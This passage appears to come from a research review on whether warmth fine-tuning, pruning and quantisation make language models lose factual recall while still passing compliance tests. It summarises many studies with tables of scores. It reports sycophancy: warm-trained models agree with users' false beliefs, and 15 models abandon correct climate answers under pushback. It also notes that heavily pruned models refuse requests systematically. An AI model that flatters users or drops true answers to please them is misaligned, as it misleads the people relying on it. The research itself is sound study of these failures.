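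The DeepSeek model came closest to silent loss in this experiment when it was trained on the original replies rather than warm ones. It lost 14 points on TriviaQA, while its share of safe replies fell by only one point. Its GSM8K score also fell, from 82% to 55%, so a maths test would have revealed the damage. Qwen3 lost 5 points on TriviaQA after the same training, but its share of safe replies fell by 6 points, enough for a safety test to detect. Shi and colleagues did not test any of the models on instruction following.

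Warm training did less harm when the training questions resembled the test questions. Shi and colleagues built a set of 4,803 such questions and had GPT-4o answer all of them warmly. After training on this set, Llama and DeepSeek kept their TriviaQA scores, and Qwen3 lost 3 points. The smaller amount of training may explain part of the difference, since the set was less than a third the size of the other one. Still, the result shows that a developer can train for a warm tone with little loss of recall.

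### Lost facts or readier agreement

Adding a sad sentence to a prompt does not change a model's weights, so it cannot remove a fact from them. The warm Llama-8B model answered 70.5% of the neutral questions correctly, but only 58.1% of the same questions when the user sounded sad. The roughly 12% of questions it missed only in the sad version are therefore access failures, because the model could produce the right answer and did not. Warm Qwen's accuracy fell by about as much. Warm Mistral Small's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 72.5% with a sad sentence, so at least 4.6 of the 15.1 points it had lost on neutral questions were still recoverable.

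Emotional remarks can also distract models that haven't been trained to sound warmer. Shi and colleagues put sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks around TriviaQA questions, which lowered Llama's score by 4 points without warmth training and by 5 points with it. The warm model in this test was the one trained on the better-matched questions, so the result doesn't directly contradict the larger effect Ibrahim and colleagues found.

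Asking for warmth in the system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, can also lower accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this with Qwen-32B, its accuracy fell by 4.1 points on neutral questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief, about 40% and 70% of the losses from warm fine-tuning. But the warm prompt raised Llama-70B's accuracy on neutral questions by 4.4 points, whereas fine-tuning had lowered it by 4.8. Shi and colleagues gave a similar prompt to GPT-4o-mini, and its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. They scored answers by exact match, so wordier answers may account for some of that drop.

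Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user, explains only part of the increase in errors. Across prompts with added sentences about mood, relationship or stakes, warm models made 7.6 points more errors than the originals when the user stated no belief, and 11.0 points more when the user stated a false one. The warm models' greater tendency to agree with a stated belief therefore accounts for about 3.4 of the 11.0 points.

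Some of the other 7.6 points may come from going along with a false idea in the question. When asked whether Denver's airport is secretly a headquarters with underground bunkers, the warm Llama-8B called the idea fascinating and encouraged the user to keep exploring. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a summary for general readers from the Oxford Internet Institute, gives a similar example: most models reject the myth that coughing stops a heart attack, but a warmer one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack". These replies soften or avoid a correction, but the model may well still hold the fact.

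TriviaQA questions rarely contain a false idea that a model could agree with, so the 4.9-point rise in errors there is the one most likely to reflect lost facts. Two of the published replies are plain errors. Warm Mistral Small said that John Swinney resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, but it was his predecessor, Alex Salmond, who resigned. Warm Llama-8B gave "flute" as the word for both an instrument and a quarter bottle of champagne, but the correct answer is "piccolo". Ibrahim and colleagues don't show how the original models answered, so the models may never have had these facts.

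They also did not ask the missed questions again in multiple-choice form or with worked examples, the checks that recovered most of the missing answers in the medical Llama model, so the TriviaQA result could reflect lost facts, failures to access them, or both. Shi and colleagues found losses after training on unaltered replies, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning could account for some of the TriviaQA result.

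Assistants that were not trained to sound warmer also make errors by agreeing with users. The five original models in the Oxford study lost an average of 4.9 points when the user stated a false belief. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models first answered accurately about the climate, showing that they could recall the facts, but abandoned those answers after users pushed back.

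Training on people's ratings of replies is one likely source of this habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that replies matching a user's stated view often earned higher ratings, and that training for those ratings could reduce truthfulness. Warm training may strengthen the habit, but Shi and colleagues' agreement test could hardly have detected this. Llama sided with the user on 96.3% of questions before warm training and 96.4% after, so the rate had almost no room to rise. The questions were also about matters of opinion in philosophy, politics and language research, where agreeing with the user is not a factual error.

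## Models with part of their weights removed

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights. Jin and colleagues (2023) found that pruned models lost recall of facts well before they lost the ability to use information in the prompt. Martra (2025), in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, pruned two small Llama models and found that their scores fell on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but rose on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Neither study ran both an open-recall test and a compliance test, so together they suggest, but don't directly show, that a model can lose factual recall and still pass compliance tests.

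### Four ways to answer

Jin and colleagues worked mainly with four models from Meta, now old: OPT with 13 and 30 billion weights, and LLaMA with 13 and 33 billion. All four were base models. The main pruning method, SparseGPT, sets individual weights to zero and adjusts the ones that remain. It passes a small sample of text through the model and, for each layer, looks for a pruned version whose output stays close to the original's. If W is the layer's original weights, W′ the pruned ones and X the layer's input, SparseGPT tries to minimize

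error = ‖WX − W′X‖²

The model gets no further training afterwards.

The team then tested the models on the three kinds of question described earlier, plus a fourth task that involves no stored facts:

1. **A question alone.** The prompt shows one worked example (a bothy in Scotland is a house) and then asks, for instance, which 1990s science-fiction series with James Belushi came from a comic strip by Bruce Wagner.
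2. **A question with evidence.** The model has to name the singer who had a 1960s number one with "Roses Are Red", and the prompt includes an article that names Bobby Vinton.
3. **A question with contradictory evidence.** The passage gives a made-up answer, which the model has to repeat.
4. **A rule to work out.** The prompt lists 32 examples, each with four whole numbers and a label, such as [5, −5, −1, 6] = −1 and [3, 5, −9, −2] = 1. A hidden rule determines the labels, and the model has to label a new set of numbers. Knowing facts about the world doesn't help.

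Jin and colleagues scored every task by exact match. They looked for the largest share of weights they could remove before the four models' average score fell by more than 5% of its original value.

| Task | Test set | Weights removed before a 5% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Question alone | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Question with evidence | TriviaQA (881 questions) | 50% |
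| Question with evidence | Natural Questions | 60% |
| Contradictory evidence | DisentQA | 70% |
| Rule from examples | Linear boundary | 60% |
| Rule from examples | Small neural network | 60% |
| Rule from examples | Decision tree | 70% |

The 5% is relative, so a model that started at 40% reaches the limit at 38%. The thresholds therefore show where the losses begin. A model pruned by 30% still recalls most of what it did before, but past that point accuracy on questions without evidence dropped quickly.

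TriviaQA gives the most direct comparison because it appears both with and without an evidence passage. Adding the passage raised the threshold from 30% to 50%. However, the version with passages used only 881 of the 7,993 questions, because the passages had to be short enough for the models to read.

Some pruned models improved at using the prompt. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model gained 9.7% on questions with contradictory evidence, and the smaller LLaMA gained 3.5% on Natural Questions with evidence. Jin and colleagues suggest that pruning may strengthen the prompt's influence on a model's predictions, but they did not test this. A weaker memory might itself help on the contradictory questions, because the remembered answer interferes less with the one in the passage.

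The rule tasks might have survived pruning because they were easy. To check, the team increased the count of numbers in each example from four to eight, and the models then tolerated the removal of 80% of their weights. With sixteen numbers, even the unpruned models did little better than chance, so that version can't test this explanation.

The gap between factual recall and use of the prompt was smaller in two repeat experiments. One used Wanda, a simpler method that leaves the remaining weights unchanged. The other applied SparseGPT to two versions of Pythia-12B, a model from a different family.

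| Experiment | TriviaQA alone | TriviaQA with evidence | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, OPT and LLaMA | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Wanda | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| SparseGPT, Pythia | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Recall declined first in all three experiments. But the paper's headline figure, that models can still use the prompt after 60–70% of their weights are removed, holds only for the main experiment. Even there, the figure for TriviaQA with evidence was only 50%.

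### Smaller models trained from the start

The same pattern appears in unpruned models. Meta trained the OPT models in several sizes on the same amount of text, so Jin and colleagues could compare a large model with smaller ones trained separately. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered the score by more than 5% on both TriviaQA and WebQuestions if the prompt contained no evidence. With the evidence in the prompt, a model with 6.7 billion weights scored within 5% of the largest one on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Learning a rule from examples also depended little on size.

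This makes it unlikely that the result is a side effect of how SparseGPT chooses which weights to remove. It also matters to an operator who replaces a large model with a smaller one from the same family. However, the comparison is too coarse to test the 30% threshold given in the paper's abstract, above which reducing a model by either approach is said to harm recall. Going from 30 to 13 billion weights is a 57% cut, and there is no OPT model in between to test.

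Jin and colleagues conjecture that storing more independent facts takes more weights, while a fairly small set of weights could hold a general procedure for learning from examples. If so, a much smaller model could keep the procedure but would lose many of the facts.

One experiment looked for where a model stores facts by removing weights from its attention and feed-forward parts separately. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights. On the linear rule task, the two removals had about the same effect. The TriviaQA difference is weaker evidence that facts are stored in the feed-forward parts than it appears, because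 those parts contain about twice as many weights as the attention parts, so removing the same percentage removes about twice as many weights.

### Using a prompt and obeying it

Copying a name from a passage is different from keeping a reply to two sentences or refusing to help with a crime. Jin and colleagues ran no compliance tests, so their work makes it plausible, but does not show, that a model can lose factual recall and still pass such tests.

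Pruning may also harm more demanding uses of the prompt more than it harms copying. Zhang and Lange (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, pruned four models that turn spoken-style requests into commands for household devices, then fine-tuned them to repair the damage. The models lost the specifics of a request before they lost its general intent. Heavy pruning also made some of them systematically refuse requests, which a test that uses harmless prompts, such as XSTest, could detect.

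### What perplexity missed

Developers have often judged pruning methods by perplexity, which was a poor indicator of these losses. When Jin and colleagues removed 30% of the weights, the perplexity of their four models rose by only about 1–3%. In the smaller LLaMA, it rose from 6.6 to 6.8.

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, reported the same problem at about the same time, using a set of tests called LLM-KICK. They pruned Vicuna, an early assistant made by fine-tuning LLaMA on ShareGPT conversations. Its perplexity changed little until they had removed 45–60% of the weights. On FreebaseQA, where the model answered trivia questions without supporting documents, several pruning methods kept the score within 5% of the original when 20–25% of the weights were removed, but none did at 30–35%. On TriviaQA, with documents in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version stayed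 within 5% of its original score up to about 40% pruning, and the 13-billion-parameter version up to about 50%.

Because Vicuna is an assistant, Jaiswal and colleagues also tested how well it handled instructions. GPT-4 rated its replies to 80 conversational questions, and the ratings held only up to about 25% pruning, roughly where recall began to fall. This doesn't rule out silent loss, because GPT-4 judged correctness and accuracy along with helpfulness, so lost facts would have lowered the ratings even if the assistant still followed instructions. A rule-based test such as IFEval would have measured instruction-following separately from recall.

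Perplexity does rise when damage is severe. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, ran some of the LLM-KICK tests on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. They pruned it in a regular pattern that some hardware can exploit, removing the smallest four of every eight neighboring weights or the smallest two of every four. FreebaseQA accuracy fell from 50.6% to 1.3% with the first pattern and 0.2% with the second, while perplexity rose from 9.7 to 60.7 and 103.0. When they instead had another language model choose which layers to prune, a little at a time, the pruned model scored 25.2% on FreebaseQA with a perplexity of 19.1. All three versions had lost about 42–43% of their weights, so the choice of weights mattered a great deal. Kodathala and Vunnam did not test instruction following or refusal.

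### Missing facts or blocked access

When a pruned model fails to recall a fact, it may have lost the fact or may still hold it but fail to produce it. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, tried to distinguish these cases with two kinds of repair. One was a learned prompt, a string of trained values placed before the user's text that leaves the model's own weights unchanged. If this prompt restores an answer, the model probably still held the fact. The other was low-rank adaptation, which adds weights that can store what the model relearns.

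The learned prompts did about as well as the added weights or better, especially on tests of world knowledge, and Hoang and colleagues conclude that compression mostly displaces knowledge rather than erasing it. This evidence is weak for pruned models. After they removed half the weights from a LLaMA model and an OPT model, each with about 7 billion weights, the best repair improved the average score over nine tasks by only 0.37%. If neither repair restores much, comparing them can't show whether the knowledge still missing was displaced or erased. The nine tasks were also multiple-choice, so they measured recognition rather than recall. The next section covers facts that pruned models recognize but fail to produce.

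### Narrower layers in Llama 3.2

Martra's method removes whole neurons from the feed-forward part of each layer. In Llama 3.2, this part takes in a list of numbers representing a token, expands it into a longer list and then shrinks it back. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Two sets of weights feed it: the "up" weights compute a value, and the "gate" weights determine how much of that value passes through. In symbols,

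h = (xW_up ⊙ SiLU(xW_gate)) W_down

where x is the input, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses most negative values, and W_down shrinks the list back to its original length.

The expansion ratio is the length of the longer list divided by the length of the input. In the 1-billion-parameter model it is 8,192 / 2,048 = 4.0, and in the 3-billion-parameter model it is 8,192 / 3,072 ≈ 2.67. Removing neurons shortens the longer list, which lowers the ratio.

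To decide which neurons to remove, Martra scored each one by the range of its incoming weights, a measure called peak-to-peak magnitude:

importance = (max + |min|) of its gate weights + (max + |min|) of its up weights

A neuron whose gate weights run from −0.2 to 0.3 and whose up weights run from −0.1 to 0.3 scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Martra removed the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from every layer, and did not retrain the model. The score depends only on the weights, so it can be calculated without sample text and does not reflect what a neuron does when the model runs.

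The main experiment used the base versions of both models. The table gives MMLU and IFEval scores in percent, along with perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Neurons removed | MMLU, 1B | IFEval, 1B | Perplexity, 1B | MMLU, 3B | IFEval, 3B | Perplexity, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1 | 10.4 | 11.6 | 56.1 | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 25.1 | 14.2 | 17.5 | 43.3 | 13.1 | 11.9 |
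| 20% | 26.6 | 12.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 | 12.2 | 15.9 |
| 30% | 26.1 | 18.1 | 38.6 | 23.1 | 15.3 | 23.4 |
| 40% | 26.9 | 15.2 | 56.3 | 25.9 | 16.5 | 42.2 |
| 50% | 26.1 | 15.3 | 117.0 | 25.6 | 16.3 | 74.8 |
| 60% | 25.5 | 13.7 | 323.0 | 25.9 | 13.3 | 162.5 |

Martra singles out an expansion ratio of 2.4 as a good balance for both models. Reaching that ratio requires removing 40% of the neurons in the smaller model but only 10% in the larger one. At that ratio, IFEval scores rose from 10.4% to 15.2% in the smaller model and from 9.4% to 13.1% in the larger, while MMLU scores fell in both.

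The loss of knowledge is clear only in the larger model. The smaller one began six points above the 25% expected from guessing and fell to chance at the first cut. The larger one lost nearly 13 points when Martra removed a tenth of its neurons. Martra describes it as keeping 77% of its original score, but it kept only 59% of its margin above chance. Its score on GSM8K, the school maths test, also fell by almost half, from 26.8% to 14.2%. Martra did not run a refusal test, and none of the 13 tests required models to recall a fact without answer options, so the study measured loss of recognition but not of open recall.

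### Why IFEval rose

The relative gains in IFEval (46% and 39%) look large because the models started so low. The smaller model went from passing 56 of 541 prompts to passing 82, and the larger from 51 to 71. Sampling error alone can shift scores this low by about 2.5 percentage points either way, but all twelve pruned versions scored higher than the models they came from, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

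Martra suggests that neurons with a narrow range of weights mainly store facts, while those with a wide range help the model follow instructions. Removing the narrow-range neurons might then also remove accidental patterns that had interfered with following instructions.

Alternatively, the damaged models may have passed more prompts by accident. Some IFEval instructions, such as avoiding commas, are easy to satisfy with broken text. Jaiswal and colleagues found that pruned Vicuna models repeated themselves more and used fewer distinct words, and such replies could pass several of IFEval's checks. The results from the heaviest pruning fit this explanation best. With 60% of its neurons removed, the smaller Llama could barely predict ordinary text, and its perplexity rose from 11.6 to 323. Yet it passed 74 prompts, 18 more than the intact model. Martra does not break down the scores by type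 of instruction, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The pattern also depends on how Martra chose which neurons to remove. Three other formulas that also use only the weights severely damaged the smaller model when Martra removed just 10% of its neurons. One added the overall sizes of the two sets of weights, another added their variances, and the third multiplied their total sizes. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 5.4 to between 407 and 1,523 with these formulas, but only to 17.9 with peak-to-peak magnitude. Martra therefore limits the finding to this one way of choosing neurons. The comparison did not include methods such as Wanda, which also use the inputs a layer receives.

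### A rise in truthfulness that probably isn't one

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, also rose. With the most weights removed, the smaller model's score increased from 37.7% to 46.6% and the larger model's from 39.2% to 45.7%. Taken at face value, these scores mean that pruning made the models more truthful even though it reduced their factual knowledge.

Martra attributes this mainly to the scoring. As in the medical study, the score, called MC2, is the share of probability on the true options. Suppose a question has two true and two false options, and a model that favors the misconception puts 30% of its probability on the true ones, for a score of 0.30. If pruning makes the model spread its probability evenly, each option gets 25% and the score rises to 0.50, even though the model has learned nothing.

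A stricter version, MC1, gives credit only if the model ranks the single correct answer first. On MC1 the smaller model rose only slightly, from 23.4% to 23.8%, and the larger fell from 25.0% to 23.9%. A real gain in truthfulness should have raised these scores too. Martra doesn't rule out such a gain, but the scoring effect is enough to explain the results.

### The instruction-tuned version

An appendix to the paper reports a repeat of the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version Meta trained to work as an assistant, with very different results. The table shows scores in percent for the base model and the assistant.

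| Neurons removed | IFEval: base / assistant | MMLU: base / assistant | GSM8K: base / assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 / 36.4 | 31.1 / 45.6 | 6.6 / 33.9 |
| 40% | 15.2 / 14.6 | 26.9 / 26.1 | 2.1 / 1.7 |
| 60% | 13.7 / 13.7 | 25.5 / 24.6 | 2.1 / 1.9 |

At the 40% cut, the assistant lost almost 22 points on IFEval, whereas the base model had gained nearly five. The assistant's MMLU score fell to about chance and its maths score to almost zero. A developer who ran IFEval on this model would have noticed the damage immediately, so this is general damage rather than a loss of recall that compliance tests miss.

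Martra notes that the pruned assistant's score matched the pruned base model's, and infers that pruning removed what instruction training had added but left the base model's own ability to follow instructions intact. The matching scores could equally mean that both models were passing only by accident, in which case the base model had little such ability to preserve.

The appendix gives results for the assistant only after cuts of 40% and 60%. It omits lighter cuts, after which an assistant would be more likely to lose factual recall but still pass compliance tests. The larger base model lost much of its MMLU score when Martra removed only 10% of its neurons, but the paper has no comparable result for an assistant.

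Results from other pruning methods give little reason to expect instruction-following to hold. When Dhoka and colleagues removed two of the same assistant's sixteen layers, it kept only 43% of its IFEval score. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (Salim, Rinartha and colleagues, 2026) reports that instruction-following collapsed well before knowledge, the reverse of Martra's main result. A later section covers this finding.

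## Pruned models that pass multiple choice and fail open questions

A pruned model can stop giving a correct answer and still choose it from a list. Wen, Sun and colleagues measured how often this happens in *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) by asking the same questions in both formats, before and after pruning. Each question came with a passage containing the answer, so the open questions did not test recall from memory. They also ran no instruction-following or refusal tests. The study therefore can't show whether pruned models lose factual recall while still passing compliance tests, but it does show that a multiple-choice score can hide worse open answers.

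### The same questions in both formats

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a set of questions that Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *TyDi QA*, had collected in 11 languages from people who wanted to know the answers. Wen and colleagues took 200 questions in each of nine languages and tested the model in four steps:

1. The original model answers each question in a few words, always picking the most probable next token (greedy decoding). A program marks the reply correct if it contains the accepted answer.
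2. The same model gets the question with four options, and its choice is the option to which it gives the highest probability.
3. The researchers keep only the questions that the model got right both ways.
4. They remove half the weights with Wanda, without retraining, and run both tests again.

Few of the questions they kept went wrong in both formats. Many became choice-only, meaning the pruned model no longer gave the answer to the open question but still picked it from the options. This happened to about 28% of the questions across all nine languages. The share was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

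These shares exaggerate the net damage. If the original model got every question right, any change in its answers counts as a loss. Wen and colleagues found that English open accuracy fell by only 1.1 points overall, which suggests that the pruned model also correctly answered some questions that the original had missed. Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, found similar turnover in a pruned model that sorted products into shop categories. Pruning changed 4.8% of cases from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right, for a net fall of one point.

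### The discovery of the Azores

Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The first token of the accepted answer had dropped to third in the pruned model's ranking, but that model still chose the right date from the four options.

The pruned model's answer is true but less precise, since 1427 is in the 15th century, yet Wen and colleagues call it incorrect. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, describe the same problem with birth dates, where a program may reject "1961" because the accepted answer gives the full date. They cite evidence that such differences in detail cause about 10–15% of the disagreements between string matching and human graders. Wen and colleagues don't report how many choice-only answers were vague and how many were false.

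### Demoted or erased

Greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked token, so an answer can vanish from the model's replies after a small change in the ranking. For the choice-only questions, the median rank of the accepted answer's first token was 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. For questions that the original model had already failed, it was 17. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning mostly demotes answers and seldom erases them. (After medical fine-tuning, by contrast, the right first token usually stayed on top.)

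The rank is weak evidence that a fact survives in the weights. A first token may be just "Around" or a single digit, which could begin many different answers. The passage also contains the answer, which makes the answer's words more probable whether or not the model learned the fact in training.

Wen and colleagues then gave the model more attempts on 100 questions per language. With beam search, it followed the five most promising partial answers at once. With sampling, it wrote ten answers, choosing each token at random from the most probable ones. They counted a question as correct if any attempt was right. In Swahili, the pruned model got 39% right with greedy decoding, 55% with beam search and 74% with ten samples.

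Across the nine languages, pruning lowered greedy accuracy by 9.1 points, from 46.9% to 37.8%. The chance of finding the correct answer among ten samples fell by only 0.7 points, from 57.0% to 56.3%, and the beam-search score fell by 2.9 points.

A model can also find the right answer by luck in ten samples, especially when the passage mentions only a few dates or names. The original model's failures give a fair comparison. Over five runs, ten samples recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's greedy failures and 19.5% of the original's. The 12-point difference is better evidence of demotion than the 31.4% alone.

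### Why a demoted answer still harms the user

The ten-sample score can stay high while a user's chances get much worse. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

Suppose pruning cuts p, the chance that a single answer is correct, from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance that at least one of ten independent samples is correct falls from 99.9% to 89%, but a user who asks once now gets the right answer 20% of the time instead of 50%.

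Most users see one reply and have no accepted answer to check it against. Asking ten times and taking the most common reply won't help if a wrong answer has become the most probable one. Extra attempts are therefore more useful to researchers diagnosing the damage than to users trying to avoid it.

Pruned models are more useful in maths and coding, where a program can often check each answer. In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) pruned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of its layers contains many separate blocks called experts, only a few of which process any one token. With half the experts removed, the model kept 92.8% of its single-attempt accuracy. Given hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem, it solved as many problems as the original.

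This recovery took much more computation after more severe pruning. With 80% of the experts removed, the model needed 1,319 attempts at each competition maths problem to match the original's results with 20, and it generated about 60 times as many tokens. Song and Zheng also tried narrowing the feed-forward layers instead, which produced a model of about the same total size as the one with half its experts. Even with the extra attempts, this model solved only 48.4% as many problems as the original. Whether pruning makes correct answers less likely or puts them out of reach therefore depends partly on what it removes.

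### One worked example

Wen and colleagues also put one worked example in the same language before each question. The table shows how many points of accuracy on open questions the model lost through pruning, with and without the example.

| Language | Choice-only share | Loss without example | Loss with one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 35% | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 34% | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 | 5.5 |
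| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 | 7.5 |

Giving the pruned model an example recovered most of the loss in Arabic, Russian and Swahili, even though an example can't restore deleted weights. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the example may have worked by showing the model what form of answer to give.

The language of the reply could partly explain this. The instruction to answer in a few words was always in English, while the passages and accepted answers were in the language tested. If the pruned model replied to a Swahili question in English, the program would usually have marked a correct answer wrong. Wen and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

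Rasymas and Kvedaras did find such replies in a pruned model. They removed half the experts from a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model and had it describe web domains for customers. Among descriptions that should have been in a language other than English, the share written in the wrong language rose from 0.2% to 6.7%. Nearly all of those were in English. Another 17%, up from 3.3%, began with the English word "This" and then continued in the right language.

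In the same study, the pruned model kept 99.1% of its average score on three tasks with short, constrained answers, but only 70.3% on two that required writing. Most of the loss on one writing task, marketing emails, came from invalid code, broken layouts and replies that never ended. The emails that passed the format checks were almost as good as before. An instruction-following test could catch failures like these, unlike silent loss. *REAP the Experts* (2025), which introduced this pruning method, also warns that multiple-choice scores and perplexity may be poor guides to the quality of a model's writing.

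### How much the choice test proves

Wen and colleagues checked three other explanations for the gap between formats.

The original model scored 90.0% on multiple choice and about 47% on open questions, so a one-point fall means something different on each test. The researchers therefore divided each fall by the accuracy the model could lose. After pruning, multiple choice accuracy fell to 86.8%, a loss of 3.2 of the 65 points above chance, or 0.05. The figure was 0.21 for open questions and 0.10 when the model saw the options but had to write its answer.

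Easy wrong options could also have raised the multiple-choice score. Replacing them with the answers spelled most like the right one lowered the original model's score to 85.0% and the pruned model's to 82.1%. The choice-only share fell only slightly, from 27.2% to 26.5%.

Finally, showing the model what an answer looks like did not by itself improve accuracy. Written answers were right 46.9% of the time with no list of options, 42.2% with only the three wrong options, and 32.1% with four unrelated options. Accuracy rose to 75.8% when the list included the right answer. The 46.9% matches the original model's greedy score, so this check probably used the unpruned model.

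None of these checks removed the passage. The wrong options were answers to other questions, so usually only the right one would have appeared in the passage. A model could pass by matching an option to the text, without knowing anything about the Azores. The harder options also came from other questions, so they have the same problem. The high multiple-choice scores therefore don't show that the pruned model still holds the facts in its weights.

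### Uneven damage across languages

Pruning cost the model 21.3 points of open accuracy in Swahili but only 1.1 in English. The way Wanda chooses weights helps explain this. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the method, which scores each weight by

importance = |w| × ‖x‖

Here |w| is the size of the weight and ‖x‖ is the strength of the input that weight receives while the model reads sample text. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores. If the sample is in English, a weight that matters mostly for Swahili may receive little input and get a low score.

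In *M-Wanda*, Choenni and Titov (2025) pruned three sizes of Llama 3 in this way and measured perplexity in 15 languages. Removing half the weights did the most harm in under-represented languages, even though the sample text covered all 15. With an English-only sample, English did not suffer this damage. Wen and colleagues also tried a balanced multilingual sample. It improved both open and multiple-choice scores but left the gap between them almost unchanged, at about 44 points.

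Clark and colleagues warn that TyDi QA scores are not comparable across languages, because each language has its own questions. The 50% in Bengali and 12% in English therefore don't mean that pruning did four times as much damage in Bengali. The type of damage may differ too. Ten samples recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where more of the answers may be lost.

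Other studies disagree about how general the pattern is. *UniComp* (2026) reports that a Llama model pruned with Wanda scored 83.7 for knowledge and 68.2 for multilingual performance, but finds no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text. Rasymas and Kvedaras found a clear difference between English and other languages in all eight comparisons on domain descriptions, but in only one of the 32 comparisons on their other tasks.

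### Models that lose recognition too

The choice-only pattern also appeared in two assistants from other developers. It affected 38.7% of the questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct had originally answered both ways, and 49.6% of those that Phi-3-mini had. On XQuAD, a set of translated questions, the figure for Qwen3-8B was 31.9%.

Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the 8- and 14-billion ones clearly lost more on open questions than on multiple choice. The smaller ones lost at least as much on multiple choice, so a developer would have seen the damage in those scores. Wen and colleagues suggest that larger models store answers with more redundancy, but they did not test this. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than those two Qwen3 models and also lost much more on open questions.

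Results on the two formats can even move in opposite directions. *ACE-Compression* (2026) describes pruned models whose multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA fell while their written answers became more similar to the reference answers. The paper cautions against treating that similarity as truthfulness.

### Questions without a passage

Evidence about open recall in pruned models is less direct. When Kodathala and Vunnam had a language model choose what to prune from Qwen3-8B, accuracy on FreebaseQA's trivia questions halved. MMLU accuracy fell from 77.4% to 56.7%, keeping 60% of its margin above chance. In the 4-billion-weight version, FreebaseQA accuracy fell from 32.4% to 2.1%, while MMLU kept 42% of its margin. The loss looked smaller on multiple choice in both models, but it was still visible. Because the two tests use different questions, the results can't show whether pruning removed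 the missing answers from the models or only ranked them lower.

Chen and colleagues asked about the same facts in both formats without a passage, but they tested a fine-tuned model. Unaltered models can show a similar split. Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models about facts in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. Reversing the questions lowered the models' accuracy in open form but not in multiple choice.

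An answer that fails to appear in ten samples from a pruned model may still be stored in the model. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave three unpruned models about 1,700 questions, again without passages, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

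## Models run at four-bit precision

Quantisation makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by rounding its numbers, often from sixteen bits to four. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports that rounding the activations of small models lowered their accuracy on factual questions by 10–23%. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rounded only the weights of somewhat larger models, and most of the four-bit versions scored 3–8% lower. Neither study tested instruction-following or refusal, so they can't show whether models that lose factual recall still pass compliance tests.

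### How rounding removes small numbers

A model's weights stay fixed, so a developer can round them once, before anyone uses the model. Its activations, the numbers that pass between layers, change with every token, so the software has to round them while the model runs.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu moved each token's activations to a grid of 15 evenly spaced values. The step between neighboring values is

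s = α × (largest absolute value in the list) / 7

and each number goes to the nearest multiple of s, up to 7s in either direction. The clipping ratio α is at most 1.

With α = 1, the numbers 0.7, −0.42, 0.26, 0.12 and −0.04 have a step of 0.1 and round to 0.7, −0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. If the first number is 7.0 instead, the step grows to 1 and the list becomes 7, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Lowering α to 0.7 then shrinks the step to 0.7, so the second number rounds to −0.7 instead of 0, but it also reduces the largest number from 7.0 to 4.9.

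The same arithmetic applies to weights, but common methods give each small group of weights its own rounding step, so one large weight affects only its group. Activations are harder to round because they contain more extreme values. In the models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu examined, the largest activation averaged between 7 and 47 times the typical size. At four bits, 93–98% of the values entering the last stage of the feed-forward part would round to zero, and the models became unusable.

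The usual remedy, called rotation, is to mix the numbers before rounding and unmix them afterwards. With two numbers a and b, the mixed pair is

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

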